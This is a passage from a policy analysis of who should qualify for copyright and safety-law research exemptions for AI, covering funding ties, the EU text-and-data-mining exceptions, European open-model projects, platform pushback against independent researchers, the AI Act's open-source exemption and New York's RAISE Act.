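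Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. By 1986 the American tobacco industry's research council had spent more than $130 million on outside research, but Abdalla and Abdalla note that most of its funding went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In the 2026 study of social media papers, company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had changed academics' interests or supported people who already preferred those topics.

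A university team with a Google grant would probably count the same number of women doctors in the million photographs as a team without one. The grant is more likely to affect whether the team studies Google's image generator next, and whether it publishes results that embarrass Google.

### *Madey v. Duke* and the university's own business

Universities also have interests apart from any sponsor's. In 1989 the physicist John Madey moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke University. He personally owned two patents that covered some of the equipment. After a dispute over how he managed the laboratory, Duke removed him as director in 1997. He resigned the next year and sued after Duke kept using the equipment.

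American judges had long recognized a narrow exemption from patent law for experiments. The trial judge in Madey's suit against Duke University thought that it protected Duke, partly because the university's patent policy said that Duke was dedicated to teaching and research and didn't do research mainly to develop patents and commercial applications. The Federal Circuit's *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) reversed that part of the decision. The appeals court held that the exemption covers only work done for amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry", and that "the profit or non-profit status of the user is not determinative" (extract in UNCTAD's *Madey v. Duke University*, 2020). Duke's research furthered its business of educating students and faculty, and also helped it attract grants and prestige.

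The court sent the case back for further proceedings, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Duke's appeal in 2003. The ruling doesn't affect the American mining exemption, which names nonprofit universities. The ruling defines business so broadly that almost no professional scientist could use the patent exemption. Attracting good students counts as Duke's business under the court's test, but it doesn't give Duke a reason to exaggerate how well a sponsor's laser works.

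The judges were still right that a university has institutional interests, and these may conflict with a researcher's. In 2023 Joan Donovan, who had studied online misinformation at Harvard, alleged that the university had shut down her project to protect its relationship with donors connected to Meta. Harvard denied it, and its nonprofit status doesn't show whose account is true.

### How OpenAI's status changed

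OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and its founders said it would not need to generate a financial return. It received about $130 million in donations. In 2018 it trained its first GPT model on more than 7,000 self-published books that researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT had gathered from a website.

The following year OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the cap on returns ended. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with shareholders' interests.

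The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company in the restructuring. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can also appoint and remove the company's directors, so it has formal control with a minority of the shares. But nearly all of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board at first, which made it a weak outside check.

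Even researchers who study industry influence classify OpenAI differently from one another. Abdalla and Abdalla put it on their list of Big Tech companies, while in 2025 Gnewuch and Ruas called it a nonprofit research organization.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI gained tax-deductible donations and probably the goodwill of scientists who didn't want to work for a company. Its history doesn't show that this status gained it a copyright exemption, since it relies on fair use, as other companies do. But a laboratory in the EU could qualify for an exemption as a research organisation, train a model on a million photographs and then become a company. The EU's definition of a research organisation has no rule about what then happens to the model.

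American charity law handles such a change better than copyright law does. The attorneys general could insist that the charity's assets continue to serve its purpose, which is one reason the Foundation received such a valuable stake. Nobody in those negotiations had the job of representing the authors whose books OpenAI had used in 2018.

University projects can become businesses too. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley started Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different AI models. Two years later, the founders turned it into a company and raised $100 million.

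### Why status may still be better than a declared purpose

Institutional status is still harder to fake than a research purpose. A company can easily describe a product as research, but it can't become an accredited university just to get access to e-books. It could set up a nonprofit, but it would give up the right to the nonprofit's profits.

Company researchers also have a tie by definition, while most academics may not. In the social media study, 79 percent of the 1,210 authors had no tie that the researchers could find, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the company support. The true share without ties must be lower, because the public records missed so much. But if a lawmaker knows only that one researcher works at Meta and another at a university, the university researcher is still the better guess for independence.

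Academics also usually have more freedom to publish bad news. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She says Google fired her in the dispute that followed, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her co-author Emily Bender kept her post at the University of Washington, and the paper was published in 2021. If every author had worked for Google, it might never have been published.

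This is a good argument for trusting universities that protect their professors' jobs. It is weaker for a small nonprofit whose staff could all lose their jobs if its one corporate donor left. A rule that makes no distinction among nonprofits therefore treats some as more independent than they are.

How much company funding matters depends on what the exemption is for. A nonprofit with company grants may do little harm to the market for photographs as long as it doesn't sell a product. But someone who checks whether a company's model is safe has to be willing to report that it isn't. For that work, nonprofit status is a poor substitute for knowing who funds the researcher, which is why the EU's rules for vetted researchers also require them to disclose their funding.

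### What disclosure and funding limits would require

Lawmakers could extend that disclosure duty to other exemptions. They would have to decide which ties count, including free computing and access to data, and how far back to look. The journals in the social media study look back three to five years. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest starting with a simple statement or checkbox, because in early 2025 the main association for language processing research still didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

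Somebody also has to check what researchers say about their funding. American drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments. Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte (2024), in *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting*, used it to look for undisclosed payments to American authors of 25 cancer drug trials. No similar US law makes AI companies report what they give computer scientists, so a regulator would have to rely on researchers' own disclosures. A reporting requirement for the companies would be easier to enforce, since a few large ones provide much of the money.

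However, readers may not react much to disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized trial, found no evidence that telling general practitioners about funding or conflicts greatly changed their confidence in a study's conclusions. Oostrom cites other research in which doctors discounted company-funded trials, so the evidence is mixed. A regulator who has to approve an exemption would at least have a reason to read the disclosure carefully.

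Limits on funding would go further. Abdalla and Abdalla favor ending or severely reducing financial ties between companies and academics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) reject a complete ban because working with companies can give academics data they couldn't get otherwise.

The effects of a limit on company funding would depend greatly on whether it applied to whole universities or to individual projects. If one company grant disqualified a whole university, Stanford and MIT would lose the exemption, and so would all their researchers who take no company money. A limit on each project would be fairer but easier to avoid, since a company could pay for a laboratory's computers while a public grant paid for the study that used them. A regulator would have to examine the laboratory's accounts and put a price on donated computing. Governments would also have to replace some of the lost funding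 so that independent academics could still afford the research.

For tests of a company's own product, advance registration might help more than either measure. Researchers would publish their plan beforehand and report the result whatever it was, which addresses the main problem Oostrom found in drug trials. Registration is less reliable when the company controls the data. Meta's election study had registered plans, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study and that the published papers didn't disclose them. Registration should work better for tests that don't need the company's help, such as asking a public chatbot the same medical questions on behalf of men and women.

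## Who is left out when status decides

A status test deliberately denies the exemption to researchers without the required status. In the EU, it also seems to help fewer eligible institutions than legislators expected, because some follow the stricter rules for companies instead of mining under Article 3.

### Seven European projects

In *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, Drabczyk and Tarkowski (2026) report on eight interviews covering seven projects. They chose technical leads, principal investigators and legal or data experts who build open-source AI systems or parts of them. Drabczyk works for Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish foundation, and Tarkowski for Open Future, a European think tank.

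| Project | Where | How it deals with copyright |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Several European countries | Assumes that Article 3 applies, but tries not to train on text whose owners have opted out |
| Repository of climate publications | International | Can rely on Article 3, but respects opt-outs |
| GAMS | Slovenia | Relies on Article 3 |
| PLLuM | Poland | Relies on Article 4 |
| SOOFI | Germany | Moved from Article 3 to Article 4 |
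| Pleias (a company) | France | Uses only openly licensed texts |
| GPT-NL | Netherlands | Uses licensed and public domain texts |

Drabczyk and Tarkowski conclude that all but one of the teams using the mining exceptions chose Article 4, the exception with the opt-out. But in their descriptions of the projects, only PLLuM and SOOFI clearly chose Article 4 as their legal basis, while OpenEuroLLM and the climate repository respect opt-outs as a precaution. Four of the five teams therefore treat a publisher's opt-out much as a company would have to.

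Funding explains much of this. The EU's Digital Europe program, which supports OpenEuroLLM, requires results that businesses can use. One interviewee said that the project followed Article 4 because of this condition, although its academic partners technically qualified for Article 3. Another said that being a scientific institution wasn't enough "because purpose matters". That is right, since a university building a commercial product might not qualify for Article 3.

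The law is also largely untested. The climate repository's team feared that someone might later decide it didn't qualify and force it to rethink the whole project. These teams may be more cautious than the law requires, since LAION kept the exception even though companies used its dataset. But that case concerned a list of links, not a language model, and the final appeal is still pending, so a university lawyer could not have promised that an open model for businesses was safe.

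Being cautious about copyright takes time and money. Some teams check rights reservations by hand, although Article 4 refers to machine-readable ones. One interviewee said that filtering out works with opt-outs written in ordinary language would use up a significant part of the project's computing budget. Teams have also rejected public collections because their copyright information was too poor. Under Article 4, teams can't keep their copies once the mining is over, which makes it harder to check or improve a model later.

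The study is a good source on what these teams did and their stated reasons for doing it. It can't show how common such choices are, because the sample is tiny and most of the projects are committed to open release. Drabczyk and Tarkowski also say they want to give policymakers arguments for defending the research exception and perhaps strengthening it.

### PLLuM and SOOFI

PLLuM is the clearer example of an eligible team that held back. Six Polish research institutions built this family of language models for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which wanted civil servants and businesses to be able to use them.

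According to the PLLuM model card, the non-commercial models were trained on about 150 billion tokens of Polish text, but the fully open ones were trained on only about 30 billion "due to copyright considerations". A Polish start-up that wants a fully open model therefore gets one trained on a fifth as much Polish. The card doesn't measure how much worse this makes the open models, and the difference may be small for some tasks because the team started from existing language models.

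The developers' paper, *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), gives a different legal explanation from the interview. It describes one set of rules for research and another for the open model. For research, the team relied on a Polish exception for teaching and science, which let them copy only short published works or parts of longer ones, within a closed group of researchers and without commercial gain. The open model could include only licensed or unprotected material, and the team needed new permission to move a text into it from the research collection.

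They also say that Polish law gave them no right to train a generative model on whole protected works without consent. This is hard to reconcile with the interviewee's statement that PLLuM relied on Article 4. Timing may explain the difference, because Poland adopted the directive's mining exceptions only in September 2024, more than three years late and well after the project had started. An early draft of the Polish law would have excluded generative AI from the exceptions.

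SOOFI is a less clear example because an industry association, KI-Bundesverband, leads it and its partners include start-ups as well as research institutes. The German economics ministry gave it €20 million for work through July 2026, according to KI-Bundesverband (2025). The team began under Article 3, the research exception, but moved to Article 4 because it doubted that Article 3 covered a model that anyone could use commercially.

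Article 4 did not stop the project. Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models* describes a first model, Soofi S, trained on 27 trillion tokens, mainly in German and English. By September 2026 its training data, methods and weights were public, according to Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026). But SOOFI did no scraping of its own. Although the project was meant to make Germany less dependent on foreign AI, its sources included datasets that the American chipmaker Nvidia had already cleaned.

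Teams working in smaller languages have less text available, so losing any of it matters more. The Slovenian GAMS team spent two years negotiating for copyrighted works in the national library's digital collection and reached an agreement only in June 2026.

### HPLT's 50 terabytes

Cleaning web pages is expensive, so it would make sense for one project to do the work and share the result. An interviewee told Drabczyk and Tarkowski that HPLT, an EU-funded academic project, used a €6 million budget to clean and refine web data. This produced 50 terabytes of text in about 200 languages. Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that nobody knows whether HPLT can legally share the text, so teams waste resources by each processing the web data separately.

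HPLT has published the text as a collection of about 30 trillion tokens that anyone can download (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025, *HPLT 3.0*). OpenEuroLLM, which has some of the same partners, already uses HPLT's data. HPLT probably didn't spend all of the €6 million on cleaning, since it also built language models and translation systems.

The researchers claim no rights in the text and grant none. Users must make sure their own use is legal, and rights holders can ask HPLT to remove material. The team also applied old robots.txt files retroactively to pages from the Internet Archive. If a site had barred crawlers from a page at any point during a crawl, which typically lasted several years, HPLT left that page out.

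These precautions don't settle whether the release is lawful, because Article 3 doesn't cover publication. HPLT publishes the text itself, which seems riskier than publishing only links, as LAION did. HPLT's terms also leave users to assess their own risk, and a large company can pay lawyers to do that more easily than a doctoral student can.

### Why Dutch universities hesitate

The Dutch universities in another study had trouble with a more basic use of Article 3, mining material that their libraries already pay for. Four members of a student-run law and policy lab at the University of Amsterdam collected interviews and questionnaires from universities, the Dutch national library, publishers and experts. Their policy brief, *Mine your own business* (de Bruijn, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025), reports that eligible institutions remain hesitant to mine.

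The main legal difficulty is the phrase "lawful access", which the directive doesn't define. The national library, for instance, couldn't tell whether the right to read a work inside its building includes the right to mine it. The library also found that researchers were generally unfamiliar with the exception. Delft University of Technology said its computing infrastructure wasn't suited to large-scale mining, a problem that changing copyright law wouldn't fix.

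Publishers' contracts also hinder mining, although the directive makes terms that block Article 3 mining unenforceable. The brief cites a 2024 study by Ana Lazarova in which only 9 of 100 library contracts allowed mining. The other 91 were unclear, restricted it or explicitly prohibited it. Publishers also impose technical limits, such as 100 articles a day.

A university that ignores a publisher's limits on downloading may lose access to its journals. In 2015 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, was downloading psychology papers to look for signs of fabricated data. Elsevier told the university that this violated its contract, and he had to stop. The EU's 2019 copyright directive would give him a stronger argument today, but his library would still have to be willing to make that argument against a publisher it depends on.

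De Bruijn and colleagues did not count abandoned projects, so their evidence shows why institutions hesitate but not how much research Europe has lost. They worked with Stichting Internet Archive, a Dutch foundation with an interest in broad mining rights. They also interviewed Paul Keller of Open Future, so their brief and Open Future's study are not fully independent. However, Keller made only modest claims for the exception, saying that it had not yet enabled previously impossible research and mainly protected universities against unfair licenses.

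Some statistical evidence suggests that permission requirements reduce research. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where scientists needed rights holders' consent. Those countries also differ in other ways, so copyright may not explain the whole gap.

### Independent researchers

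People outside universities rarely leave a record of research they never started. In most documented cases, a platform blocked or threatened someone, rather than a court rejecting their claim to an exemption. These cases still matter because a university-only exemption would not have protected the people involved.

In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a British developer, and demanded that he withdraw Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that emptied a user's news feed. Researchers at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland had been interested in using it to study how the feed affects people's happiness. Barclay withdrew the tool rather than risk a lawsuit.

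Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had more support when he planned a similar tool. In 2024, lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute helped him ask a federal court to declare it lawful. The judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman had not built the tool yet, but he had been able to seek a ruling without first risking a lawsuit from Facebook.

University status didn't protect Zuckerman's other work. McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng (2025), in *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research*, report that YouTube blocked the computers their team used to collect random samples of videos. The team had estimated that YouTube holds about 15 billion videos, a figure the company doesn't publish. They worked without permission partly to avoid needing Google's approval for each project. Hostility from X and Reddit forced colleagues at other institutions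 to abandon projects.

A platform can block a professor's computer as well as a hobbyist's. Giving hobbyists the same copyright exemption as professors would not unblock anyone's computer, but it would remove one of the legal claims hobbyists could face.

### Journalists and campaign groups

In January 2019 Facebook changed its website in a way that disabled a tool from ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom. Volunteers had used the tool to collect more than 100,000 political ads and information about whom the advertisers were targeting. Facebook said it was enforcing its rules against software that collects data without permission.

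De Bruijn and colleagues read Article 3 as excluding journalists, and they warn that this makes it harder for reporters to draw accurate conclusions from large datasets. Journalists have some protections, such as the right to quote and special treatment in data protection law. They can also mine under Article 4, but a company could opt its website out, which would make it harder for a newspaper to analyze thousands of the site's pages.

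Campaign groups have a similar problem, because research is often not their main goal. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, studied Instagram with the help of about 1,500 volunteers who installed a browser extension. It reported in 2020 that the platform seemed to favor pictures of people showing bare skin. The following year Facebook accused the group of breaking its terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project, though Facebook denied making one.

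X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it gathered data for reports critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The Center still had to pay for its defense, which a smaller group might not have been able to afford.

Any of these outsiders could look for a university partner, since Article 3 lets a research organisation work with others if it leads the project. This is a practical option for a newspaper with good academic contacts, but less useful for a group whose research might embarrass one of the university's donors, or for a reporter who has to publish next week.

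### Small companies and company scientists

De Bruijn and colleagues conclude that a small company can never use Article 3 alone, even for non-commercial research. Article 4 may still be enough, although HowardsHome, a small news monitoring company, had to defend itself in court against claims by DPG Media and other publishers. The publishers had used robots.txt to block certain AI crawlers by name. In 2024 an Amsterdam court did not accept this as a valid opt-out against HowardsHome and rejected the claims.

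Pleias, a small company, avoids this risk by training only on openly licensed texts. Its representative expects copyright law to change and wants models that will be legal whatever happens. The company also believes in open data on principle and saves the cost of checking opt-outs, but it accepts that its models may be less capable than ones trained on the whole web.

Scientists at large companies usually have lawyers and can often buy a license, so fewer of them have to abandon their work, but they can still lose access to useful tools. In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the weights of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of biological molecules, only for non-commercial use by universities, nonprofits and similar bodies. A biologist at a drug company could not use them even for basic research.

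Although this was a private license rather than a law, it worked like a status test. Other scientists responded by building substitutes. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 that same month, on terms that allow commercial use. Company scientists thus got a comparable tool fairly quickly, but building it meant repeating some of DeepMind's work. They could not replace a collection of copyrighted articles in the same way.

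### Does a status test restrain large companies?

Supporters of a status test want the biggest AI companies to pay for the works they use, and some do. McGrady and colleagues mention Reddit's licensing agreement with Google. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

Small companies can't make deals of that size. Checking opt-outs also costs them about as much as it costs a large company, because the web is just as big for both. A computing bill that would use up a start-up's budget is trivial for Google. Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that this burden falls mainly on research organisations and smaller laboratories, although they interviewed no large company for comparison.

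Lawsuits widen the gap between large and small companies. Anthropic could afford to settle a lawsuit over pirated books and kept releasing models. Thomson Reuters's lawsuit made it impossible for Ross Intelligence to raise more money, and Ross shut down in early 2021, before any court had ruled on whether its training was fair use. Even a generous research exemption might not have covered Ross's product, so the company's failure is better evidence of the effects of litigation on small companies than of the effects of a status test.

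The evidence that a status test burdens small developers is weak, but stronger than the evidence that it restrains large ones. Large companies can pay for licenses, rely on fair use in the United States, or mine works under Article 4 where rightsholders haven't opted out. Nobody seems to have measured whether the EU's status test has changed the number of AI start-ups or the market share of the largest companies.

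Abolishing the status test might not help small companies compete, because large ones would gain the same freedom and could use it on a larger scale. Cheaper ways to comply would help small companies more. Some of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees want a single opt-out format and legal protection for developers who follow it in good faith.

Revenue sharing can also make licensing affordable. GPT-NL, which the Dutch research institute TNO is building, gives publishers a share of its revenue based on how much text they supply and how much of it the project uses. Publishers then share the risk that the model earns little, and the developer doesn't need hundreds of millions of dollars at the start.

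## Can limits on the results replace limits on the researcher?

GPT-NL's revenue sharing pays publishers when the model earns money, whoever uses it. Lawmakers could similarly write an exemption that lets more people do the research but controls what happens to the results.

Limits on results matter mostly for datasets and models. If the four researchers with the million photographs publish only the share of doctors who are women, nobody can use that number in place of a photograph. But publishing the dataset makes it easier for other people to copy the pictures, and images from a trained generator may compete with the photographers' work.

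### Judging developers by how they release a model

The developers whom Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed want the EU's research exception to depend on how a developer releases a model, not on who trains it. Only developers that published their weights and code under open licenses would qualify. The interviewees suggest using the AI Act's definition of open-source AI. Basing the exception on how models are released would let them keep it while meeting their funders' demands for models that businesses can use.

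The study describes the interviewees' proposal once with a requirement that the project also have public funding and once without it. The requirement makes a big difference, because without it Meta could perhaps ignore opt-outs just by publishing a model, which the requirement would prevent.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski themselves are more cautious. They want lawmakers to confirm that research organisations and heritage institutions keep the Article 3 exception when they publish model weights under open terms. This would reassure the universities behind PLLuM, but it would not help a hobbyist or a small company like Pleias, because the exception would still depend on the researcher's status.

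### Why open release may increase company use

An open license lets companies use a model for free. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says that people who receive an open-source model should be able to modify it and redistribute their version under proprietary terms, unless the license requires them to keep the same terms. A company could therefore take a university's model, improve it and sell it without publishing the improvements. Large companies are well placed to do this because they already have computers and customers.

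The effect would be greater if companies could qualify for the exception themselves. Suppose an AI company trains an image generator on photographs whose owners have opted out, publishes the weights, and uses the same weights in a paid service. It has met the release condition and still has its product. Its competitors can use the model too, which hurts the company but also leaves the photographers worse off, because they now compete with several sellers instead of one.

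Open release doesn't keep companies out, but it is worth encouraging because it stops a sponsor from keeping the results to itself and lets outsiders study the model.

### Who would enforce each limit, and how companies could avoid it

A non-commercial license, one of Atkinson's four conditions, is meant to keep companies out directly. The university or nonprofit that published the model would normally have to enforce it, and a university may not want to sue a company that funds its laboratories. Lawmakers could let photographers enforce the condition too. But the license may have a weak legal basis, since courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. A company could also use the restricted model's answers to train a new one, which would contain none of the original weights.

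Share-alike terms would let the company sell its version but make it pass on the same freedoms. The publisher would again have to enforce the terms. Many apply only when someone distributes a modified version, so a company can avoid them by keeping the model on its own servers and selling access. Careful developers may also give up material they could have used. The GPT-NL team left out Wikipedia, which has a share-alike license, because it couldn't tell whether the finished model would need the same license. This considerably weakened the training data, even though people generally assumed that nobody would object.

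A developer can restrict a model to verified researchers by checking people before sending them the files, but the restriction fails if one of them shares a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Keeping the weights on a secure server would reduce this risk but make some experiments harder.

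Under GPT-NL's dual license, research use is free and commercial use requires a fee. The research institute TNO is building the model with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. According to Drabczyk and Tarkowski, the project needs the commercial fees to fund further development. Its developers also assume that Dutch competition law would not let them put publicly funded AI on the market for free.

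The arrangement has attracted news publishers. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that they would supply archives from more than 30 titles, which TNO expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports a public budget of €13.5 million and says that five organizations began feasibility studies in late February 2026, with a wider commercial rollout planned for the second half of the year.

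TNO has a good reason to enforce the license because it loses income whenever a company uses the model commercially without paying. It releases the weights under a controlled license, which it says lets it know who uses the model. A company could still ask a university partner to run the model under the research license, or describe product development as research. GPT-NL also had the publishers' permission, so it shows that dual licensing can win over willing rights holders, but not that the same license would be fair to a photographer who had refused.

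That photographer would get some money if developers had to pay once their product was on sale. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory license for training AI on works that developers had accessed lawfully. Rights holders couldn't refuse, but developers would pay a share of their revenue once they commercialized the system, and a central body would collect the money.

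The payments could be small. Suppose a start-up earns €2 million a year from an image generator and owes 3 percent of that. If it trained on a million photographs, their owners would share €60,000, or six cents per picture. An agency with 200,000 of the pictures would get €12,000, while most individual photographers would get almost nothing. The collecting body would need the power to inspect companies' accounts, because a company could build the generator into a phone or a search engine and claim to earn nothing from it.

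Rights holders can also ask for something other than money. The Slovenian National Library opened its collection to the GAMS team on condition that the library receive the resulting datasets, which it can then offer to other researchers.

Another approach is to restore the ordinary duties when someone commercializes the research, as the AI Act does when a research model goes on the market. A regulator enforces this rule, so photographers don't have to pay for a lawsuit. But one organization may train the model and another may sell it. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Even then, its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added.

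The company doesn't have to account for the photographs in the original model, even if the university used them despite opt-outs, though it may have other duties for the product it builds. Requiring the company to get permission for every photograph after training would also be unrealistic. It would instead have to pay for them collectively or train a new model.

### The AI Act's exemption for open-source models

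The AI Act's open-source exemption has no status test. Meta can qualify as easily as a university if it meets the conditions:

- the license lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model
- the provider doesn't charge for the model or otherwise make money from access to it
- the weights and information about the model's design and use are public
- the model does not pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations

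A qualifying provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The Commission explains that publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained it on or whether it respected copyright. So the exemption mostly removes duties that openness makes less necessary, which is a sensible way to match a benefit to a limit on results.

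The conditions conflict with several of the tools above. A license that allows only research or non-commercial use disqualifies a model, so a developer that followed Atkinson's proposal would lose the exemption. Dual licensing counts as making money from the model, so GPT-NL wouldn't qualify either. Share-alike terms are acceptable. A developer may also verify users for safety reasons if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, but it can't admit only researchers.

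The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. A company can follow them and still earn a lot, because the guidelines allow it to sell optional support or a premium version with advanced features. For example, it could publish a basic model to attract programmers and charge for the better one. It couldn't require everyone to use its own website and show them paid advertisements there, since the guidelines treat that as payment too.

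### New York's university exclusion

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a substantially different one on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

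The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. Under the same text, if a developer gave someone else full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient took on the developer's duties. A company that bought a powerful model outright from a university would therefore have had to comply.

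This transfer rule would have been easy to avoid. The university could have made the transfer incomplete by keeping one small right, such as permission to use the model in teaching. Open release would not have triggered the rule either, because downloaders get a license rather than full ownership.

The 2026 version keeps the university exclusion but drops the transfer rule. The university exclusion in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026) now covers only colleges and universities in New York, and still only for academic research on AI models. The 2026 version also excludes Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's universities shared computing power, whether or not its work is academic research.

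Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that buys a finished model and runs it unchanged doesn't meet that definition. The closest remaining provision requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement when a model changes owners, but it doesn't make the buyer a developer.

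The gap is narrower than it looks. A buyer such as Google already counts as a developer because of its own models, and the Act's duties probably extend to models it acquires. A buyer that retrains the model might also count, since the computing total includes the original training, though the wording is open to dispute. A company that has never trained such a model is the most likely to escape the duties. Such sales may be rare anyway, because hardly any university can afford training on this scale.

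The exclusion matters most to rich universities. Many of the Act's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Columbia and New York University easily exceed. A small nonprofit laboratory would not have those duties even without the exclusion.

New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced a dedicated enforcement team on November 17. The Act's definitions don't cover whether a university's work with a company is still academic research, so the team may have to decide.

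### Five cases under five tests

The table applies each approach in a typical form. "Yes" means that the research exemption or safe harbor would cover the person or organization.

| Case | Status | Purpose | Conduct | Vetting | Limits on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university releases open weights | Yes | Yes, unless it is really developing a product | Yes, if it had lawful access to the data and kept it secure | Yes, if a reviewer approves the project and the release | Yes if the rule requires openness, no if it forbids commercial use |
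| A company-funded nonprofit publishes a dataset | Yes, unless the company controls it and gets the data early | Probably | Yes, on the same conditions | Depends on the funding | Only if the limits also bind later users |
| A company employee tests a rival's model | No | Unclear | Yes, if the employee does no harm and reports flaws | Unlikely without the rival's consent | Yes, if the employer can't train on the answers |
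| A hobbyist studies a million photographs | No | Yes, if the study is genuine | Yes, if the copies stay secure | Possible, but burdensome | Yes, if only the findings come out |
| A for-profit auditor examines a company's model | No | Doubtful, because auditing is a paid service | Yes, if it protects confidential material | Yes, if it is competent and independent | Yes, if it publishes only its conclusions |

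Supporters of limits on results disagree about the university's case. Atkinson would deny the university the exemption because it allows commercial use, while the interviewees in the Open Future study would grant the exemption because the university releases the model openly. They differ because Atkinson wants to protect authors from unpaid commercial use, and the interviewees want the public to be able to use what it paid for.

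A status test covers the funder's influence on the nonprofit before publication, while a limit on results covers what companies do with the dataset afterward. The limit seems more useful here because any company can download the dataset.

The employee and the hobbyist fail the status test for reasons that have little to do with the harm they might cause. The rival can repeat the employee's test to check whether the flaw is real, and the hobbyist's percentage doesn't replace anyone's photograph. A status test makes more sense if the employee or the hobbyist wants to publish a dataset or a model.

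Whether the auditor seeks a profit matters less than whether it depends on the company it is checking. Openness is an advantage in a university's model, but the auditor needs the opposite limit, a ban on publishing the weights it inspects, because releasing them could do great damage.

### A combined rule

A law could use each test where it works best:

1. Anyone may copy works they can lawfully access to answer a research question that they wrote down beforehand, and anyone may test a public AI system. They must keep copies secure, avoid harm and report flaws promptly.
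2. A regulator must approve anyone who wants private data, unreleased weights or a company's internal records.
3. Researchers may publish their findings freely. If they publish a dataset, it must include the opt-outs that apply to each work.
4. A company can't sell a model that it, or a nonprofit it controls, trained under the exemption. Anyone else who sells a product built on such a model pays rights holders a share of the revenue and takes on the developer's safety duties.

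The university could then release its weights openly. A start-up that built an image generator on them would pay the 3 percent, and the photographers wouldn't need to sue anyone. The university would charge nothing, so its license might still count as open source under the AI Act, though the Commission would have to confirm that.

The nonprofit could publish its dataset and keep its funder. A company that downloaded the pictures would still need its own legal basis, but it could no longer say that the opt-outs had gone missing. The employee could test the rival's chatbot and publish a dangerous flaw after the agreed delay, but the employer could not train a model on the chatbot's answers. The hobbyist could count the doctors without joining a university. The auditor would need approval, and the regulator would consider the auditor's competence and other business with the company it audits,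 not its profits.

The fourth part of the rule keeps a status test because payment alone would not be enough there. If a company could sell a model it had trained under the exemption, it could call every training run research, ignore the opt-outs and pay 3 percent afterward, and photographers would lose the power to refuse. If the rule barred the company but not its nonprofits, the company could do the same thing through one of them. Someone would therefore still have to investigate who controls the nonprofit, as under the EU's current definition.

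Publishers would object to the first part because company laboratories might stop buying licenses for internal research. Lawmakers could reduce that loss by excluding archives sold specifically for mining, as the American exemption for e-books does.

The fourth part would be the hardest to enforce. A regulator could require sellers to name the models they build on and make payment a condition of selling in its country, even for products made abroad. But a company could train a new model on the university model's answers without naming the original, and the regulator might need the company's training records to prove that it had done so.
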